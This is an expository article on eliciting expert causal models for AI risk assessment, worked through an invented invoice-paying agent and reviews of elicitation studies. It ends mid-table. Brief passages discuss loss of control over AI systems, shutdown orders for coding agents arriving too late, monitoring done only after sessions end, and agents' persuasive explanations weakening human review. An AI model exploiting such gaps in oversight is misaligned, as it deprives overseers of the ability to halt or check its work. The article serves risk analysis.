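# Eliciting expert causal models for AI risk assessment and checking their reliability

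## What an expert causal model is and why AI risk assessment uses one

An expert causal model is a diagram of what specialists believe causes what, usually with probabilities attached. Its variables stand for things that can turn out one way or another, such as whether a safeguard works. An arrow from one variable to another means the specialists believe that changing the first would change the second. Analysts in medicine, fault detection and intelligence have used these models for some time, and since about 2025 researchers have begun to build them for AI. They aim to estimate how likely an AI system is to cause a given harm in its *deployment setting*, meaning the system together with the people, tools, safeguards and procedures around it.

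The judgements come from an *elicitation*, a planned procedure for obtaining experts' opinions in a form that others can record, combine and check. The experts form a *panel*, and a *facilitator* runs the procedure without contributing judgements. Elicitation takes time and money, and AI laboratories already have plenty of test results for their systems, which raises the question of why those results are not enough.

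### Capability and risk

Most of the numbers used in AI risk assessment measure capability, meaning how many of a set of tasks a system can complete. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the leading companies' safety frameworks also set their thresholds on capability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, defines risk by how often something can go wrong and what happens if it does. Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying three factors: how often a chain of events begins, the probability that it runs to its end, and the size of the harm when it does. A benchmark score is relevant to only a few steps in that chain. It doesn't measure how many people will try to start the chain or who is ready to stop them, so Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI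 Risk Management*, treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output.

A laboratory trial gives some idea of how wide the gap between benchmark scores and practical help can be. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work, without a teacher, through tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading language models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Models of that generation did very well on biology benchmarks, but only four of the 77 people with access to them (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports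 that access to language models did help novices with computer-based biology problems, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

The models may still have made a difference in the laboratory. Nine completions are too few to reveal a moderate effect, and when Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the evidence from every task, they estimated the ratio of success rates on a typical task at about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also more than a year out of date. But moving from the screen to the laboratory bench clearly brought further difficulties. For instance, the models often generated wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Risk modellers would treat the internet-only group as the *baseline*, meaning the risk without the AI system's help, and call the increase when that help is available *uplift*. Somebody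 has to estimate how uplift on a benchmark translates into uplift in the laboratory, because the two are separate quantities.

Attackers' choices matter as well. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) examined past trends in phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to extract money or passwords. Language models could write convincing phishing emails by 2023, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported attacks that year. An industry group's count fell sharply when Freenom, a service that gave away web domains, shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably never what limited phishing, though they allow that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the new tools. The figures are too old to describe phishing today, but they show how an assessor who measured only the quality of the emails could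 have missed a more important variable, the supply of free domains.

Benchmark scores can also fail to reflect harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what benchmarks may leave out (tools, users, permissions, incentives) and separates a system's ability to do something from its propensity to do it. For example, a system may be able to forge a signature but never try. If it tries on average once in a thousand runs, a test of fifty runs will probably not include an attempt, but a company that runs it a million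 times can expect about a thousand.

### Why ask experts

Ideally, an assessor would measure every link in the chain under realistic conditions or count past incidents. Touzet and colleagues find that neither is workable for most AI harms, because the incident record is thin and test environments close to real use are impractical to build. Experts can supply some of the missing information, such as how fraud teams behave in a busy month or how long a virologist takes to learn cell culture. Asking experts is standard practice in nuclear safety for the same reason. Touzet and colleagues also note that experts are prone to biases, that a rigorous procedure is expensive, and that outsiders have trouble validating the answers.

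Experts' numerical estimates are easier to check than concerns written in prose. Murray and colleagues observe that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is difficult to falsify, whereas anyone can check a forecast of ten times more against the next year's losses. Attaching numbers to separate steps also shows where two experts disagree. However, a percentage can suggest false precision, and people give numbers more weight than they deserve. Touzet and colleagues warn that a quantitative estimate is only as valid as its assumptions. Regulators have started to ask for models of this sort, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) complain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the rules leave the methods largely undefined.

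### An invented example: the invoice agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices, and the harm being assessed is paying a forged one. An automatic filter screens incoming invoices, the agent decides whether to accept each one, and a human reviewer looks at what the agent proposes to pay. The company pays a forged invoice only if all three fail to catch it.

One week in five is busy, and a forgery is equally likely to arrive in any week. Once we know whether a week is busy, the three failures are independent, so learning that one has occurred does not change the probability of the others. These are the chances of each failure:

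| Failure | Busy week | Any other week |
|---|---|---|
| Filter misses the forgery | 60% | 10% |
| Agent accepts the forgery | 30% | 30% |
| Reviewer misses the forgery | 50% | 10% |

Safety engineers have two classic ways of drawing such a situation. One, the *fault tree*, works backwards from the failure. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, asks what would cause it, and joins the answers with AND where every cause must occur or OR where any one is enough. According to the *Fault tree* entry in the NRC's glossary, the branching continues down to components and operator actions for which the analyst has data on failure rates. In the invoice case, the top event is payment of the forgery, and a single AND joins the three failures beneath it. Engineers look in particular for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. Here the only one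 contains all three failures. If the company let the agent pay small invoices without review, the tree would gain an OR and a new cut set with just two members. An auditor would reasonably look at that set first because it requires fewer failures.

An *event tree* runs forwards from something that challenges the system, splitting at each safeguard into a branch for success and a branch for failure. In a reactor's event tree, every path ends in a safe recovery or in core damage (NRC, *Event tree*). The invoice agent's tree begins when a forgery arrives and has four endings: the filter stops it, the agent rejects it, the reviewer catches it, or the company pays. The University of Idaho's textbook chapter *Event trees* recommends the method especially for accidents that several safeguards are meant to prevent, so it suits the invoice agent well. Nuclear engineers combine event trees with fault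 trees by making each safety system in the event tree the starting point of a fault tree, which traces how that system could fail (NRC, *Top event*). By Jackson and colleagues' account, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of this combination to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

Jackson and colleagues doubt that the method works for AI without much adaptation, because it assumes that engineers can list in advance the ways a system can fail. A language model in an open-ended environment can fail in ways nobody listed, and its output can hide the error. The invoice agent is an easy case in this respect, with one job and one harm. But its filter and reviewer both do worse in busy weeks, so they tend to fail together, and the trees above leave this out.

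### The causal graph and its probabilities

A *causal graph* shows that feature explicitly. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X would change Y, and no sequence of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The invoice graph has five variables: busy week, filter misses, agent accepts, reviewer misses, and forgery paid. Two arrows run from busy week, one to filter misses and one to reviewer misses. Three more run to forgery paid, one from each of the failures. Busy week is therefore a *common cause*, a variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together. A missing arrow is also an assumption. The modeller draws no arrow from busy week to agent accepts, and so assumes that workload makes no difference to the agent.

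An arrow marks a *direct* cause, but whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the modeller chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) notes that a direct cause can become an indirect one when someone adds a variable between it and its effect. If the reviewer misses more forgeries in busy weeks because there is less time for each invoice, a graph with an arrow straight from busy week to the reviewer's misses could be correct, and so could a fuller graph that puts minutes per invoice between them.

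The graph becomes a *Bayesian network* once each variable has a *probability table*, which lists how likely the variable is to take each value for every combination of its direct causes' values. The table for filter misses has two rows, 60% for a busy week and 10% for any other. The graph lets one compute the probability of any combination of values by multiplying together the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Five yes-or-no variables have 32 possible combinations, so without a graph a panel would have to supply 31 probabilities. With the graph it supplies six: one for busy weeks, two for the filter, two for the reviewer and one for the agent. The table for forgery paid needs no estimates because it follows from the company's procedure.

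The chance that the company pays a given forgery is then

0.3 × (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.0204, or 2.04%.

The first product inside the brackets covers ordinary weeks and the second covers busy ones, which account for most of the risk. The chance of payment is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9%, in a busy week and 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.3%, in any other week. The agent rejects 70% of forgeries in both. If its maker had tested it and published that figure, the figure would be accurate all year, but the risk would still vary thirtyfold with the workload of the people and software around the agent. The 2.04% is only the middle of the three factors that Murray and colleagues multiply. With the same safeguards, a company that receives twice as many forgeries should expect to pay twice as many.

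### Observing and intervening

Because the graph is causal, the company can also use it to predict the effects of a change. Common causes can mislead here by making one failure look like the cause of another. Suppose an auditor sends many test forgeries through all three checks, whatever the other checks decide, and records the results. The filter misses 20% of the forgeries and the reviewer misses 18%, but the reviewer misses 34% of those that the filter missed. This is because a miss by the filter means the week was probably busy (60% of its misses fall in busy weeks), and the reviewer does badly in busy weeks. The filter's failure doesn't itself make the reviewer worse.

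Now suppose that the company is considering switching the filter off. It should expect to pay 0.3 × 0.18, or 5.4%, of forgeries. With the filter off, every forgery gets past it in every week, so a miss is no longer evidence about the workload, and the reviewer still misses 18%. Multiplying the agent's 30% by the 34% from the auditor's records would give 10.2%, which is wrong because it treats switching the filter off as if it were the same as observing it fail. The usual notation distinguishes the two. Pr(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when one *observes* that X has the value x, and Pr(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability when one *intervenes* to give X that value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on the graph, an intervention erases the arrows that lead into the variable and leaves everything else as it was.

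Records of past cases alone, however many there are, cannot show what an intervention would do. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, a study of caribou herds, explains that an analyst also needs either an experiment or a graph of all the causal paths between the intervention and the outcome, including those through common causes. Decisions about AI safeguards are decisions to intervene, and nobody has run most of the experiments, which is a good reason to ask experts for a causal graph as well as probabilities.

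### Structure, parameters and reliability

The variables and arrows of a model are its *structure*, and the probabilities and quantities attached to them are its *parameters*. Experts can be wrong about either, and Jackson and colleagues note that both are disputed in work on catastrophic AI risk. Structural errors are harder to see. For example, the 5.4% figure depends on the model having no arrow from the filter to the reviewer. If switching off the filter would send the reviewer so many extra invoices that they began to skim, the true figure is higher, and checking the six probabilities more carefully would not reveal the error.

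The choice of variables also sets the boundary of the system. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for American nuclear engineers, distinguishes an outer boundary, which determines how much the analysis covers, from a limit of resolution, which determines how detailed it is. The invoice model leaves the forger outside the outer boundary. A forger who learned when the busy weeks fall could send every forgery then, and the company's risk per forgery would rise from 2.04% to 9% even if the company changed nothing.

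Vesely and colleagues describe a decision as a direct outcome of the model behind it, so a gross error in the model becomes a gross error in the decision. A reliable expert causal model has to meet three conditions. It must contain the right variables and arrows for the question. Its numbers must be close to the true frequencies where those exist and reflect the real uncertainty where they do not. Another panel of comparable experts, following the same procedure, must arrive at much the same result. Reproducibility is the easiest condition to test and the easiest to overrate, because two panels with the same training may well leave out the same arrow. Checking the model against later outcomes is also a weak test. Even if 2.04% is exactly right, a company that receives 34 forgeries in 34 different weeks has about an even chance of paying none of them, and a clean record of that length would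 do little to distinguish 2.04% from 1% or 3%.

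## Setting the question and choosing the experts

Whether the difference between 1% and 3% matters depends on how the company will use the answer. So before anyone interviews an expert, someone has to settle which decision the model will inform, which events count, what kind of diagram to draw and whom to ask.

### The decision and the event

If the company will keep the agent only if it pays fewer than 3% of forgeries, the decision depends on the agent's 30% acceptance rate. If the true rate were 45%, the company would pay 3.06% and exceed its limit. But if the company only wants to know whether the filter or the reviewer is worth more, it can leave the agent's rate out of the interviews. It would pay 5.4% of forgeries without the filter and 6% without the reviewer. Both figures are proportional to the agent's rate, so the reviewer is worth more whatever that rate is.

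In their report on a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson and colleagues expect AI risk assessment to need several models, partly because the models will serve different purposes. A model for checking whether harm is below a limit should be clearest near that limit and may have to use cautious, upper-end estimates. A model for ranking safeguards has to get the causal pathways right, but rough numbers may be enough. Two such models can give different estimates of the yearly damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order. Jackson and colleagues also warn that a model covering only some of the ways to cause harm gives only a lower bound on total harm, so it is poor evidence that the total is below a limit.

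The wording of the event needs as much care. If the 34 forgeries from the previous section all arrive in one year, an expert asked how likely the company is to pay a forged invoice could reasonably answer 2.04%, the chance of paying any given one, or about 50%, the chance of paying at least one. The problem is worse with vaguer harms. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found that some researchers use "loss of control" for a permanent loss of human oversight and others for a temporary departure from intended behaviour. Two panels using those definitions would estimate different things. Their study defines it as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. It also sets the boundary of the analysis at the company that develops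 the system, and leaves most of the later effects on society to a separate analysis.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives assessors a form to fill in at the start. The form records the period covered, the exact version of the system, whether the results are meant to apply to later versions, and which safeguards the assessors are assuming. With those details, the company's question becomes what share of the forged invoices that arrive in the next twelve months it will pay, using the present agent, filter and review procedure.

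That still leaves doubtful cases, such as a real supplier inflating a bill or the bank reversing a payment the next morning. In this example, an invoice is forged if the account it names does not belong to the supplier who is owed the money. The company has paid once the money leaves its account, even if it later gets the money back. An easy way to test such definitions is to have two people separately sort the same twenty past invoices, and to rewrite the definitions until the two agree.

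### Choosing the form of the model

The fault trees and event trees of the previous section are the simplest option. Carlucci and colleagues rejected both for their study of AI coding agents inside a laboratory. The trees trace harm to the failure of individual parts and assume an identifiable trigger, but people may lose control of a system gradually. Trees can mislead even in the invoice case, where an engineer who multiplied the average failure rates of the three checks, as if they were independent, would get a 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.18, or 1.08%, chance that all three fail. The table compares that tree with the causal graph, which includes busy weeks.

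| Check removed | Forgeries paid, according to the tree | Forgeries paid, according to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08% | 2.04% |
| Filter | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Agent's check | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| Reviewer | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The agent's check is the least valuable of the three according to the tree but the most valuable according to the graph, because it is the only one that works as well in busy weeks as in others. The engineer could fix this by drawing separate trees for busy weeks and other weeks, but would first have to know that busy weeks matter.

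A Bayesian network can represent the common cause but has two weaknesses of its own. First, its probability tables grow quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Second, the graph cannot contain a loop. Suppose reviewers see the agent get things right for months and start to read less carefully, then become careful again when the company discovers that it has paid a forgery. The reviewers' care affects payments, and payments affect their care. The modeller can handle this by copying the graph for each month, with an arrow from March's payments to April's care, but a year of the invoice model would then have 60 variables. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible but see the extra parameters as a drawback, and mention keeping the model simple and updating it often as an alternative.

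*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, handles loops directly because it treats safety as a problem of control. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists the method's four steps, taken from its handbook. First, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Second, they draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Third, they look for *unsafe control actions*, which are orders that never come, do harm when they come, come too early or too late, or stop too soon or go on too long. Fourth, they work out how each unsafe action could happen.

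For example, suppose payments go to the bank at noon unless the reviewer has put a hold on them, and a hold takes an hour to reach the payment system. A reviewer who spots a forgery at 11:30 is therefore too late to stop the payment. A fault tree would probably miss this because no part has failed. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar problem with coding agents, where an order to shut one down can arrive after the damage because approval is slow or the warning was delayed. They note that both Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring their agents after a session ends, by which time a reviewer may already have accepted the code.

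STPA does not produce probabilities, though. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the hazards they found because the public record has no data on frequency, and a ranking would have looked better founded than it was. They also expect different analysts to draw different control structures from the same documents. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the effort STPA takes limits its use. Language models can do some of the work, but that creates new hazards, such as a report going out before anyone has resolved its errors. Since the invoice company wants a percentage, its main model should be a Bayesian network. A short STPA beforehand would still be worthwhile because it could reveal problems, like the noon deadline, that belong in the network.

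### How much detail to include

Adding variables makes a diagram look more like the real world and can reveal dependencies that a coarse model hides. But participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the evidence now available justifies more complexity. Each new variable needs data or a guess, and the number of pairs that might vary together grows faster than the number of variables. Five parameters make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely a safe assumption. For instance, a language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

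Splitting a step into smaller ones also lets errors accumulate. Suppose the panel splits the agent's acceptance of a forgery into five steps, all of which must go wrong, and its estimate for each is 10% too high. The product is then too high by a factor of 1.1⁵, or 1.61, so a 30% chance that the agent accepts the forgery is estimated as 48%. If the five errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error in the product would be about 22%. Splitting a step therefore helps only if the panel can estimate the pieces considerably better than the whole.

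Estimating the checks separately sometimes helps, for example when the company has good test records for the filter but none for the three checks together. A sensible rule is to keep a variable if somebody has evidence about it and removing it could change the decision. "Busy week" easily meets this rule, because leaving it out would remove three of the model's six estimates but nearly halve the answer. "Minutes per invoice" does not meet it, unless the company is thinking of hiring a second reviewer.

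### Searching for hazards

A panel can only estimate the hazards that somebody has thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues' framework adapts risk assessment methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries to AI, and is meant to make the search for hazards systematic. It is designed for breadth, with some loss of depth. Assessors work through a list of a system's characteristics in four categories: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its *affordances* (the tools, permissions and surroundings that let it act) and the areas of life where harm could occur.

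For each characteristic, the assessors carry out a *bottleneck analysis*, in which they hold everything else fixed and imagine that characteristic at its highest plausible level. For example, if the invoice agent can only propose payments, a forger has to get a forged invoice past it. If its permissions also let it edit suppliers' bank details, a forger could trick it into redirecting the payment for a genuine invoice, which a filter for forged invoices wouldn't catch. The company's question, as worded above, doesn't cover that case either, so the assessors may need to rewrite it.

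The assessors also consider how the system could do harm through incompetence and through competence. The agent might misread an invoice, or it might write such persuasive summaries that the reviewer stops checking. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar danger with coding agents, whose explanations reach the reviewer along with the code. Even a careful reviewer may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The invoice graph has no arrow from the agent to the reviewer to show this influence, so the facilitator should raise it with the panel. The assessors then look for combinations of characteristics, such as persuasive writing together with access to the reviewer's queue. They trace chains of events forwards from each characteristic to a harm, and backwards from each harm to what made it possible.

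The framework's scoring is less useful here than its search. Its lowest severity level for financial damage starts at $10 million, more than most companies would lose to a forged invoice. Most of its likelihood bands span a factor of ten, and all eight percentages in the table above fall in the same band, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The bands therefore couldn't be used to rank the three checks or to show that the risk is below 3%. They make more sense for unprecedented catastrophes, where an order-of-magnitude estimate may be the best anyone can make. Under the framework, assessors who still disagree after discussion keep the highest estimate. This is cautious, and it works better for checking whether a risk is below a limit than for ranking safeguards.

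Experts who reviewed the framework liked how it breaks scenarios down and works in both directions. But Wisakanto and colleagues left it to later studies to test how many hazards it finds and whether different assessors agree. They also warn that assessors may fixate on the ready-made categories and examples. A facilitator can reduce that risk by asking the panel for hazards before showing them the categories and examples.

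### What different experts know

Probably no one can answer every question in even the small invoice model. Fraud investigators know how forgers work and what a good forgery looks like. AI researchers know how the agent's behaviour might change with a new version, or when a document contains hidden instructions, but they may not know how an accounts department works at the end of the month. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that meaningful estimates require people who understand both the field and AI, and that such people are very scarce.

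Operating staff are easy to overlook because their knowledge rarely appears in documents. Safety researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, which the procedures describe, from *work as done*. Carlucci and colleagues used a method that depends on observing work as done, but they had only public documents. They could show how a laboratory's safeguards might all weaken together as exceptions pile up and reviewers get more to read, but not whether this was happening. In the invoice company, the clerk who clears the queue at month's end is probably the most likely to mention busy weeks, while the finance director may know only that every invoice gets a review.

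Trained forecasters know less about the subject than specialists, but they have practice in stating probabilities and checking them against outcomes. Jackson and colleagues report that well-calibrated generalists may match specialists on certain estimation tasks. If so, credentials are an unreliable guide to who will give accurate numbers. The workshop left open whether this holds for highly technical questions, such as how much a given capability helps with one step of a cyberattack. Seniority is also an unreliable guide. Someone can learn a lot about how forgeries get through in thirty years of fraud prevention, but that doesn't guarantee that the things they call 20% likely happen one time in five, especially if they seldom hear about the forgeries they missed. The facilitator can measure this directly by asking questions with known answers, and later use the results to weight the experts.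 The workshop also discussed using language models as panellists, which raises separate issues.

It seems reasonable to rely on specialists and operating staff for the model's structure, and to ask forecasters for the probabilities after they have heard the others' reasons.

### Size, recruitment and briefing

How many experts to invite depends on how similar they are. Suppose each expert's error has variance *v*, and the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The average of *n* estimates then has an error variance of

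*v* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

If *r* is 0.3, five experts reduce the variance to 0.44*v* and twenty reduce it to about 0.34*v*, but no number of experts can bring it below 0.3*v*. If *r* is 0.1, five experts reduce it to 0.28*v*. Five people with different backgrounds can therefore do better than a hundred who trained together and read the same reports. Jackson and colleagues also point out that broad participation, though it can make a process more legitimate, makes agreement harder and gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure.

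One way to recruit experts is to find at least two people with first-hand knowledge of each variable on the draft list, preferably from different employers. For the invoice agent, that might mean two fraud investigators, two invoice reviewers, two engineers who have run similar agents and two forecasters. Asking panellists to suggest others is convenient but tends to produce a panel of people who think alike.

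Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without prior data, such as test results or incident reports, so the briefing should state the agent's version, tools and permissions, and give its test results, including the failures. If possible, panellists should also spend an afternoon trying forgeries on the agent themselves, because anyone whose impressions date from last year's systems is likely to underestimate it. They should not see the developer's own risk estimate until they have given theirs, since it may pull them all towards the same number.

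### Conflicts of interest and access

The hardest role to decide is that of staff from the laboratory that built the agent. They know the system best, but their pay and shares may depend on how safe it appears. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that bad incentives could distort an assessment systematically. Averaging would not remove an error that several staff members share. The facilitator could ask them to answer factual questions in writing, share the answers with the whole panel, and report any probabilities they give separately from the panel's average. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' study suggested a similar division for whole models, with developers producing a first version and outside evaluators challenging or extending it.

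Other panellists have interests too. A company that sells fraud filters gains from a high estimate. A clerk may worry about losing work to the agent, or about being blamed for forgeries that got through. Declarations of employment, investments and recent clients help to identify the company's interest but not the clerk's worries. Jackson and colleagues recommend legal protection for organisations that disclose risks in good faith, and a company can do something similar by promising not to discipline staff for describing how they really review invoices.

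An outside auditor, who should not also sell services to the developer, needs more information than the public. Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing summary figures and giving a designated auditor the full operational data in confidence. The data would cover how much of the agents' activity is monitored, how long it takes to act on an alert, how the reviewers' workload compares with their capacity, and how many exceptions to the rules have built up. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also favoured levels of disclosure. They thought the structure of a model is often more useful to share than its parameters, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere.

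The invoice auditor needs both. Given only the yearly failure rate of each check, the auditor would arrive at the tree's 1.08%. The auditor could not correct this mistake from the company's ordinary records, because when the filter stops a forgery, nobody finds out whether the reviewer would have caught it. The company therefore has to allow the trial-forgery test described in the previous section, in both busy and quiet weeks.

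## Drawing the causal graph out of experts

Once the panel is chosen, the facilitator interviews the experts one at a time, so that each gives a view before hearing anyone else's. The facilitator asks about the graph's structure before asking for probabilities. Wilkerson and Smith (2018), in *Customised Structural Elicitation*, point out that eliciting probabilities takes a lot of time, so it makes sense to get the graph right first. They also observe that people usually hold their beliefs about structure more firmly than their numbers.

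### What a missing common cause does to the answer

Suppose the first interview is with a fraud investigator who knows all three checks but has never worked in an accounts department, and who doesn't mention busy weeks. The investigator's graph has only four variables: the three failures and the payment of a forgery, with an arrow from each failure to the payment. The investigator then gives the correct average failure rate for each check over the year. Nothing in the graph connects the failures, so the investigator multiplies the averages, as the engineer with the fault tree did:

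0.20 × 0.30 × 0.18 = 0.0108, or 1.08%.

The true figure is 2.04%, nearly twice as high. Let *p* be the share of weeks that are busy, *a* the agent's acceptance rate, and *f* and *r* the amounts by which a busy week raises the miss rates of the filter and the reviewer. The investigator's answer is too low by

*a* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *f* × *r*.

In this case that is 0.3 × 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.96 percentage points, which is the whole gap. Because *f* and *r* are multiplied together, if an expert forgets a condition, the error is large only when that condition substantially weakens both checks. If busy weeks raised the reviewer's miss rate by only two points, leaving them out would change the estimate by about 0.05 points.

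This mistake is hard to catch by checking the investigator's answers, because all of them, including the three averages, are correct. Even if the facilitator asked of all six pairs of variables whether one causes the other, correct answers would reproduce the same faulty graph, since the filter's failures don't cause the reviewer's. Long experience may not help either. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews theoretical work in which people who don't attend to a variable at the start may never learn that it matters, and may grow more confident in the variables they do watch. A field study found this pattern among seaweed farmers.

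### Turning an expert's words into a graph

The most natural way to elicit structure is to let the expert describe the system freely and have an analyst turn the description into a graph. This avoids suggesting ideas to the expert, but the analyst has to interpret what the expert said.

In *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) used this method to survey more than 10,000 US households and 111 academic economists about the surge in inflation of 2021 and 2022. They asked respondents to explain its causes in full sentences. Trained research assistants then turned the answers into graphs, choosing from a list of 17 factors such as the energy crisis and government spending. In the main surveys, two assistants coded each answer separately. When one recorded a factor, the other also recorded it 88% of the time. For a connection between two particular factors, the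 figure was 77%.

Ambuehl and colleagues also applied a stricter measure to the same data and found that the two coders produced exactly the same graph 51% of the time. This measures how consistently two people read the same text. It doesn't show how often the graph was right, whether the respondent would have accepted it, or whether two experts would agree. An exact match is also a demanding standard. If one coder draws three connections and the other has an independent 77% chance of matching each, all three will match only 46% of the time.

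Agreement was more worrying for graphs with an indirect effect, such as an energy crisis that disrupts supply chains, which in turn raises prices. When one coder drew such a graph, the other drew the same one only 21% of the time. Many of the remaining graphs were just lists of factors that each pointed straight at inflation. Risk models depend on indirect effects and common causes, so 21% is probably the better guide to how well an analyst would do with only a transcript. A facilitator can do better by reading the graph back to the expert, arrow by arrow, before the interview ends. Ambuehl and colleagues suggest that verbal descriptions may be enough to identify the variables an expert has in mind, but that identifying the relations between them may need a more formal method.

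### Drawing, listing and judging pairs

One method is to have the expert draw the graph. Drawing is quick and shows the whole system at once, but Ambuehl and colleagues doubt that people understand their own diagrams as an analyst would. An arrow only allows for a direct influence, whereas a missing arrow rules one out, so an expert who draws three arrows and stops may not realise how many influences they have ruled out.

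Alternatively, the facilitator can ask the expert to list each variable's direct causes, which takes one question per variable, or to judge every pair of variables. With *n* variables there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the invoice model's five variables make 10 pairs and twelve variables make 66.

*A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure* (Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues, 2025) compared drawing a causal graph with answering questions about pairs of parts. The researchers asked members of the public, recruited online, how household objects work. One group drew arrows between an object's parts. The other answered questions about removing a part, such as whether a desk lamp's bulb would still give light if someone removed the outlet. The researchers then compared the resulting graphs with their own graph of each object.

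| Objects | Method | Real links found | Absent links wrongly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lights, 4 to 6 parts | Drawing | 54% | 12% |
| Four lights, 4 to 6 parts | Questions | 75% | 18% |
| Ten other objects, 5 to 12 parts | Drawing | 29% | 9% |
| Ten other objects, 5 to 12 parts | Questions | 54% | 23% |

People who answered questions found many more of the real links but also reported more false ones. After Tatlidil and colleagues adjusted for their greater readiness to report a link, they still distinguished real links from false ones better, although this advantage was statistically clear for only three of the ten more complex objects. The researchers guess that the questions made people consider links they would otherwise have overlooked.

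For a risk model, this seems a good tradeoff. A false arrow requires the panel to make some extra estimates, which may reveal that the arrow makes no difference, whereas a missing arrow leaves nothing to check. Other evidence also weighs against relying on drawings. In an experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, people interacted with a system of three yes-or-no variables for 100 rounds, then drew their causal beliefs and also stated them as a list of probabilities. The lists predicted their later choices well, while the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the lists. It isn't settled how closely people's beliefs resemble causal graphs. Ambuehl and Huang (2026), in *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, registered further experiments on that question.

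Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown (2004), in *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*, found that judging pairs produced more elaborate maps than freehand drawing, but participants found it harder, less engaging and less representative of their beliefs. Experts asked to judge dozens of pairs may not give the later ones much thought.

Asking about pairs of variables also creates a logical problem. *Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) shows that even an expert who knows the true graph will produce a wrong one if the facilitator mentions only two variables at a time. For example, an expert asked whether smoking causes respiratory disease says yes, and the analyst draws an arrow from one to the other. If lung damage is also on the list, the graph should instead have an arrow from smoking to lung damage and another from lung damage to respiratory disease. With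 a perfect expert, each variable gets one false arrow for every variable it affects only indirectly. In the invoice graph, busy week affects two variables directly and a third, forgery paid, only indirectly, so the analyst would add one false arrow, from busy week to forgery paid.

With this procedure, a perfect expert never puts an effect before its cause, but real people are less reliable. Vashishtha and colleagues had 15 people with undergraduate-level scientific training judge four small graphs, and their answers about pairs of variables produced loops in two of them. When people judged three variables at a time, there were no loops and fewer wrong arrows, though on the largest graph the average number of errors fell only from 11.67 to 11.33. This method also benefited from having ties broken by a stand-in for an expert who knew the correct graph. Twelve variables make 220 groups of three,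 so few panels could use the method in full. An easier precaution is to keep the whole list of variables in front of the expert and ask about intermediate steps.

### An interview that works backwards from the harm

These findings favour combining methods. The facilitator can let the expert talk freely to collect variables, then work backwards from the harm to list its causes, and ask about pairs of variables only where missing a connection would have serious consequences.

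For the invoice agent, the interview might open with "The company has just paid a forged invoice. What went wrong?" The expert names the three failures. For each one, the facilitator asks what makes it more or less likely, then asks the same about each answer, stopping at the boundary of the system or at causes nobody has evidence about. The facilitator then asks three questions about each proposed arrow and a fourth about each pair of safeguards.

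| Question | Invoice example | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| What would change if someone changed this? | If temporary staff took over the extra work, would the filter miss fewer forgeries? | Correlations that the expert has taken for causes |
| By what mechanism? | How can a busy week affect a piece of software? | Arrows that the expert cannot explain |
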